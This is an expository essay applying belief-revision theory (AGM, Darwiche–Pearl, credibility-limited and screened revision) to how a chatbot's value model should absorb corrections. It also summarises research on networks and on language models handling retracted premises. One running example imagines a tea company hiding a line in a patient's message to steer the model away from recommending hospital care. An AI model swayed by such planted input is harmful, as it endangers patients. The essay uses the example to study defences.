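Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argue that the AGM postulates permit improper responses to sequences of observations, and they add four more postulates. In the table, K is a belief state, and the equals sign means two states contain the same beliefs.

| Postulate | In symbols | Example |
|---|---|---|
| DP1 | If q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | The person says that Short beats Frank, then that Short beats both other replies. The model ends with the beliefs that the second statement alone would have produced. |
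| DP2 | If q implies ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q = K ∗ q | The person says that Short beats Frank, then takes it back and says that Frank beats Short. The model returns to F, G, S. |
| DP3 | If K ∗ q implies p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q implies p | On hearing that Short beats Gentle, the model would still hold F over G. It must also do so if the person has just confirmed F over G. |
| DP4 | If K ∗ q does not imply ¬p, then (K ∗ p) ∗ q does not imply ¬p | On hearing that Short beats Frank, the model would leave F over G undecided. If the person has just confirmed F over G, the model must not reject it. |

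Each postulate limits how the ranking may change when the input is p. DP1 preserves the relative ranking of the orders in which p is true, and DP2 does the same for those in which p is false. If an order in which p is true ranks above one in which p is false, DP3 keeps it above. If it ranks at least as high, DP4 keeps it at least as high.

DP2 is the most useful of the four for a value model because it lets people undo their mistakes, but it can also discard wishes they still hold. Suppose the model contains nothing about what matters to a patient, and the patient says, "I want candour and warmth", then later, "Actually, not candour." The second statement contradicts the first as a whole, so DP2 requires the model to drop the wish for warmth as well. A developer can avoid this by entering the two wishes as separate corrections, provided the revision rule then keeps the unaffected one.

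Some rules that satisfy all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates still discard earlier beliefs that the new input doesn't contradict. Jin and Thielscher retell an example in which an observer sees a strange animal, takes it for a bird, and then notices that it is red. An expert reports that it is not a bird. The observer should still believe that it is red, but under a rule called natural revision the observer loses that belief too. Natural revision moves only the most plausible possibilities that fit the input to the top of the ranking and leaves the rest of the order unchanged, so later revisions can easily remove a new belief. Jin and Thielscher conclude that the AGM and Darwiche–Pearl postulates together are too permissive.

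### When the order of two corrections matters

Lexicographic revision, at the opposite extreme, ranks every possibility that fits the input above every one that does not, as a radical upgrade does in dynamic preference logic. Both rules satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, but they can produce different results from the same two statements.

| Statements, in order of arrival | Natural revision | Lexicographic revision |
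|---|---|---|
| S over F, then F over G | S, F, G | S, F, G |
| F over G, then S over F | G, S, F or S, F, G | S, F, G |

The model already held F over G, so the person's confirmation changes nothing under natural revision, and the next correction puts F over G in doubt again. Lexicographic revision gives the confirmed comparison a higher rank. Friedman and Halpern argue more generally that hearing something one already believes can reasonably strengthen that belief. Jin and Thielscher propose an extra postulate, Independence, which would also make the model keep F over G here. *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) also excludes natural revision from its admissible operators, although it uses natural revision as one step of a more cautious rule.

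Lexicographic revision also handles the ring badly, because it keeps the two latest comparisons and drops the oldest. If the three comparisons arrive in the order F over G, G over S, S over F, the result is G, S, F, whatever the original ranking was. The dropped comparison, F over G, is the one the person affirmed 18 times out of 20. The developer's script did the opposite and skipped late arrivals, which is no better justified. Jin and Thielscher think lexicographic revision is arguably suitable only when the agent has full confidence in the new evidence, and few developers could have that much confidence in every message a chatbot receives.

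### Machine learning as iterated belief change

Neural networks also change through a long series of small corrections. In *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*, Aravanis (2025) asks whether belief revision can describe that process. He considers feed-forward networks whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1, trained by backpropagation, the standard method of adjusting a network's weights to reduce its errors. Such a network with one output computes a truth table, which can also be expressed as a logical formula. Aravanis treats that formula and its consequences as the network's belief set, so each update of the weights takes the network from one belief set to the next.

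An earlier paper by Aravanis described every update as a full meet revision followed by a full meet contraction. Full meet revision, which keeps no old beliefs after a conflict, violates DP2. The new theorem instead uses lexicographic revision, which satisfies the Darwiche–Pearl postulates, and moderate contraction, its counterpart, which satisfies the corresponding postulates for removing beliefs. In the usual case, the revision accounts for the inputs whose output the update changed from 1 to 0, and the contraction accounts for those that changed from 0 to 1. One revision function and one contraction function then describe all of training.

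The theorem requires that, as training proceeds, the set of inputs on which the network's output differs from that of any given later version never gains a member. With binary outputs, this means that the answer to each input can change at most once during training. Aravanis says that networks often meet this condition and gives two examples. A network with three inputs learned to report whether at least two of them were on, and its accuracy rose from 50% to 100% in four stages that met the condition. Another learned to tell handwritten zeros from ones and classified 29 of its 30 training images correctly. Each image had 100 black or white pixels, which allow about 10³⁰ inputs, so no experiment could check the condition for all of them.

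This condition excludes the most important case for repeated correction, in which a network's answer changes twice. For example, a network might prefer Frank to Short, learn the reverse from a mistaken label, and then learn to prefer Frank again. The theorem therefore does not show that training can undo a mistake in the way DP2 requires.

The theorem also leaves open how a network arrives at its beliefs. Aravanis constructs the two sentences for each update from the belief sets before and after it, so the sentences describe a change that has already happened. A belief set counts as consistent here if the network outputs 1 for at least one input. A network that compares two replies at a time could therefore rank Frank above Gentle, Gentle above Short and Short above Frank, and its belief set would still count as consistent.

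In principle the approach extends to larger networks, because any digital input can be written in binary and a network with many outputs can be treated as many networks with one output each. But a language model's truth table would be too large to write out, and Aravanis tested only much smaller networks. Building learners from revision rules may be more practical. Aravanis cites a system by Schwind and colleagues that learns through gradual revisions and is competitive with standard methods at sorting examples into two classes.

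### Rejecting some of the input

All the rules so far satisfy Success, so they require accepting every new input. Friedman and Halpern give the example of a scientist who believes that heavy objects fall faster than light ones. She drops a textbook and a light novel from the Tower of Pisa and sees them land together. She probably won't abandon her theory after one trial, though repeated trials may persuade her.

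Without Success, a value model could reject manipulative input, but it could also reject a justified correction. Suppose a company that sells herbal tea hides a line in a patient's message saying that this patient would rather hear about tea than about going to hospital. The model has learned the opposite, and rejecting the line would protect it from manipulation. But suppose instead that the person who judged the replies has found out that frightened patients do read to the end, and now reports F over S. The model holds S over F, and rejecting the new report would preserve its mistake.

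Semi-revision adds the input to the belief base and then consolidates the result, so the input can lose:

A ? p = (A ∪ {p})!

The model rejects the line about tea if its preference for hospital advice is more entrenched. It accepts the judge's correction only if the correction outranks S over F. If the correction and S over F tie, consolidation drops both, and the chatbot has no preference between Frank and Short until someone adds one. The developer must therefore decide how much weight each input deserves as soon as it arrives.

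David Makinson's screened revision instead protects a set of core beliefs. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the agent accepts an input if it is consistent with the core beliefs it currently holds, and then revises without removing any of them. If hospital advice is in the core, the model rejects the hidden line however often the company repeats it. It accepts the judge's correction unless the developer has put S over F in the core. But if the company wrote only that the patient likes replies to mention its tea, the model would accept that, because it does not contradict the core, and give up any ordinary belief that conflicted with it.

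Credibility-limited revision is more general. Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, start with a set C of credible sentences, which the developer can choose in any way:

K ∘ p = K ∗ p if p is in C, and K otherwise

| Method | Line about tea | Judge's correction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary AGM revision | Accepted | Accepted |
| Semi-revision | Rejected if hospital advice is more entrenched | Accepted if it is more entrenched than S over F |
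| Screened revision | Rejected if hospital advice is in the core | Accepted unless it contradicts the core |
| Credibility-limited revision | Rejected if it is not in C | Accepted if it is in C |

Hansson and colleagues consider four conditions on C: equivalent sentences are treated alike, whatever follows from a credible sentence is credible, "p or q" is credible only if p or q is, and no contradiction is credible. They prove that a filter that meets these conditions accepts and rejects exactly the same sentences as one that protects some set of core beliefs. A developer who uses such a filter has therefore chosen a core, perhaps without writing it down, and should ask whether anyone would defend it.

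Other versions allow a partial response. In selective revision, the agent can accept one part of an input and ignore the rest, which helps when a sound correction and a manipulative line arrive in the same message. *Two level credibility-limited revisions* (Garapa, 2022) adds a middle level of credibility, at which the agent drops the belief that the input contradicts but doesn't accept the input. If the judge's correction were at that level, the chatbot would stop preferring Short to Frank and could ask for confirmation. The company could exploit the same rule, since a half-credible line about tea would be enough to erase the preference for hospital advice.

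*Interval Orders, Biorders and Credibility-limited Belief Revision* (2026) derives the filter from the ranking of possibilities, so the developer does not need a separate list. The agent ignores an input if, among the possibilities in which the input is true, none counts as best.

### Stability against openness

These filters assess an input by its content, so if "F over S" is credible from the judge, it is equally credible from the tea company. A filter strict enough to stop every manipulation will also stop some corrections, most often corrections to the beliefs the developer was surest of. A protected core is open to Wei Dai's objection that such schemes fix values before people have thought them through.

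In credibility-limited revision, a rejected input changes nothing, so repeating an honest complaint a hundred times doesn't make it more likely to be accepted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes improvement operators, which make a rejected sentence a little more plausible each time, so that the agent may accept it later. This could help the scientist at Pisa, but it could also help a company that can send the same sentence a thousand times.

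Friedman and Halpern suggest a better starting point in their treatment of unreliable sensors. The agent can be certain of what a sensor reads while doubting that the reading is correct. A value model could likewise always accept "the judge reported F over S" and "an unverified line in a message favoured tea", and decide separately what each report shows about the person's values. Success would then hold for the reports, and the developer could weigh them by source. If a trusted source later turned out to be unreliable, the reports would still be available to reassess. This seems to me the most promising way to ease the conflict, although somebody still has to decide which sources to trust.

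### What language models do when a reason is withdrawn

People also correct a system by withdrawing a reason. If Short beat Frank both because it was quicker to read and because it avoided jargon, a person who stops caring about reading time still has a reason to prefer Short. Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether language models handle such withdrawals correctly. They used ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, far weaker than the leading models of 2026.

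Each test has two stages. In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate with priority or, if none has priority, the one with the highest score. Candidates A, B and C score 7, 9 and 5, and B has priority. After the model answers, the user withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again. B is still correct because it has the highest score. In a matching set of cases, another candidate has the highest score, so the answer should change. The other three data sets test the tracking of events in short stories (bAbI) and logical inference (FOLIO and ProofWriter).

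| Data set | Correct before retraction | Correct when the answer should stay | Correct when the answer should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority task | 100.0% | 46.7% | 93.1% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% |

On three of the four data sets, the models did worse when they should have kept their answer. The priority task gives the clearest evidence, since every model had solved it before the retraction. On ProofWriter, the models were wrong almost half the time to begin with, so many of the later mistakes may be ordinary logic errors. Larger models did not always do better. On the priority task, Llama-3.1-8B kept 91.1% of the answers it should have kept, while the larger Qwen3-14B kept 17.1%.

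Writing out brief reasoning first raised the 46.7% to 74.5%. Some of that reasoning shows the model's mistake, which was to leave the candidate who had lost priority out of the comparison. Telling models to review the remaining evidence helped much less. Across the data sets, it improved accuracy on answers that should not change by 3.2 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for a general instruction to be accurate.

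Training worked better. When Park and colleagues fine-tuned five of the models on each data set, accuracy on answers that should stay the same rose by 32 to 53 points on average. But models trained only on the priority task gained just 2 to 6 points on the other three, so they may have learned the task's format more than a general skill.

The study tested facts and rules, and people's values may behave differently. But if a chatbot handled values the same way, someone could often overturn one of its preferences by discrediting only one of the reasons for it.

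### The cost of doing it exactly

A belief base with recorded reasons would handle the priority task correctly by design, because the system would remove the withdrawn statement and recompute what follows from the rest. Truth maintenance systems, which Jon Doyle introduced in 1979, before AGM theory, recorded which assumptions supported each conclusion. Park and colleagues suggest that external memory and symbolic reasoning may help language models in a similar way.

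Three replies have six possible orders, but ten have more than 3.6 million and twenty have about 2.4 billion billion, so no system could store a ranking of all the orders. A developer could instead store the list of corrections and work out the consequences when needed, which takes less memory but more computation. AGM revision is co-NP-complete in the worst case, and a system that revises after every message may have to do that much computation each time.

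Exact revision is therefore infeasible for many large applications. Almeida and Casals note that researchers still don't understand well how far each approximation departs from the postulates. Some researchers have designed anytime algorithms, which can stop early with a usable answer. Others have classified approximate operators by the postulates they satisfy, leaving implementation to future work.

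The survey's roadmap starts with the older systems. Almeida and Casals argue that the designers of these systems had to care about speed and about processing one input at a time, whereas AGM theory offers little guidance on data structures or algorithms. They compare the systems with the AGM postulates to find techniques a modern implementation could reuse. They consider the theory of belief bases mature enough to build into working agents, and plan to follow the survey with computational blueprints that combine the older techniques with formal guarantees.
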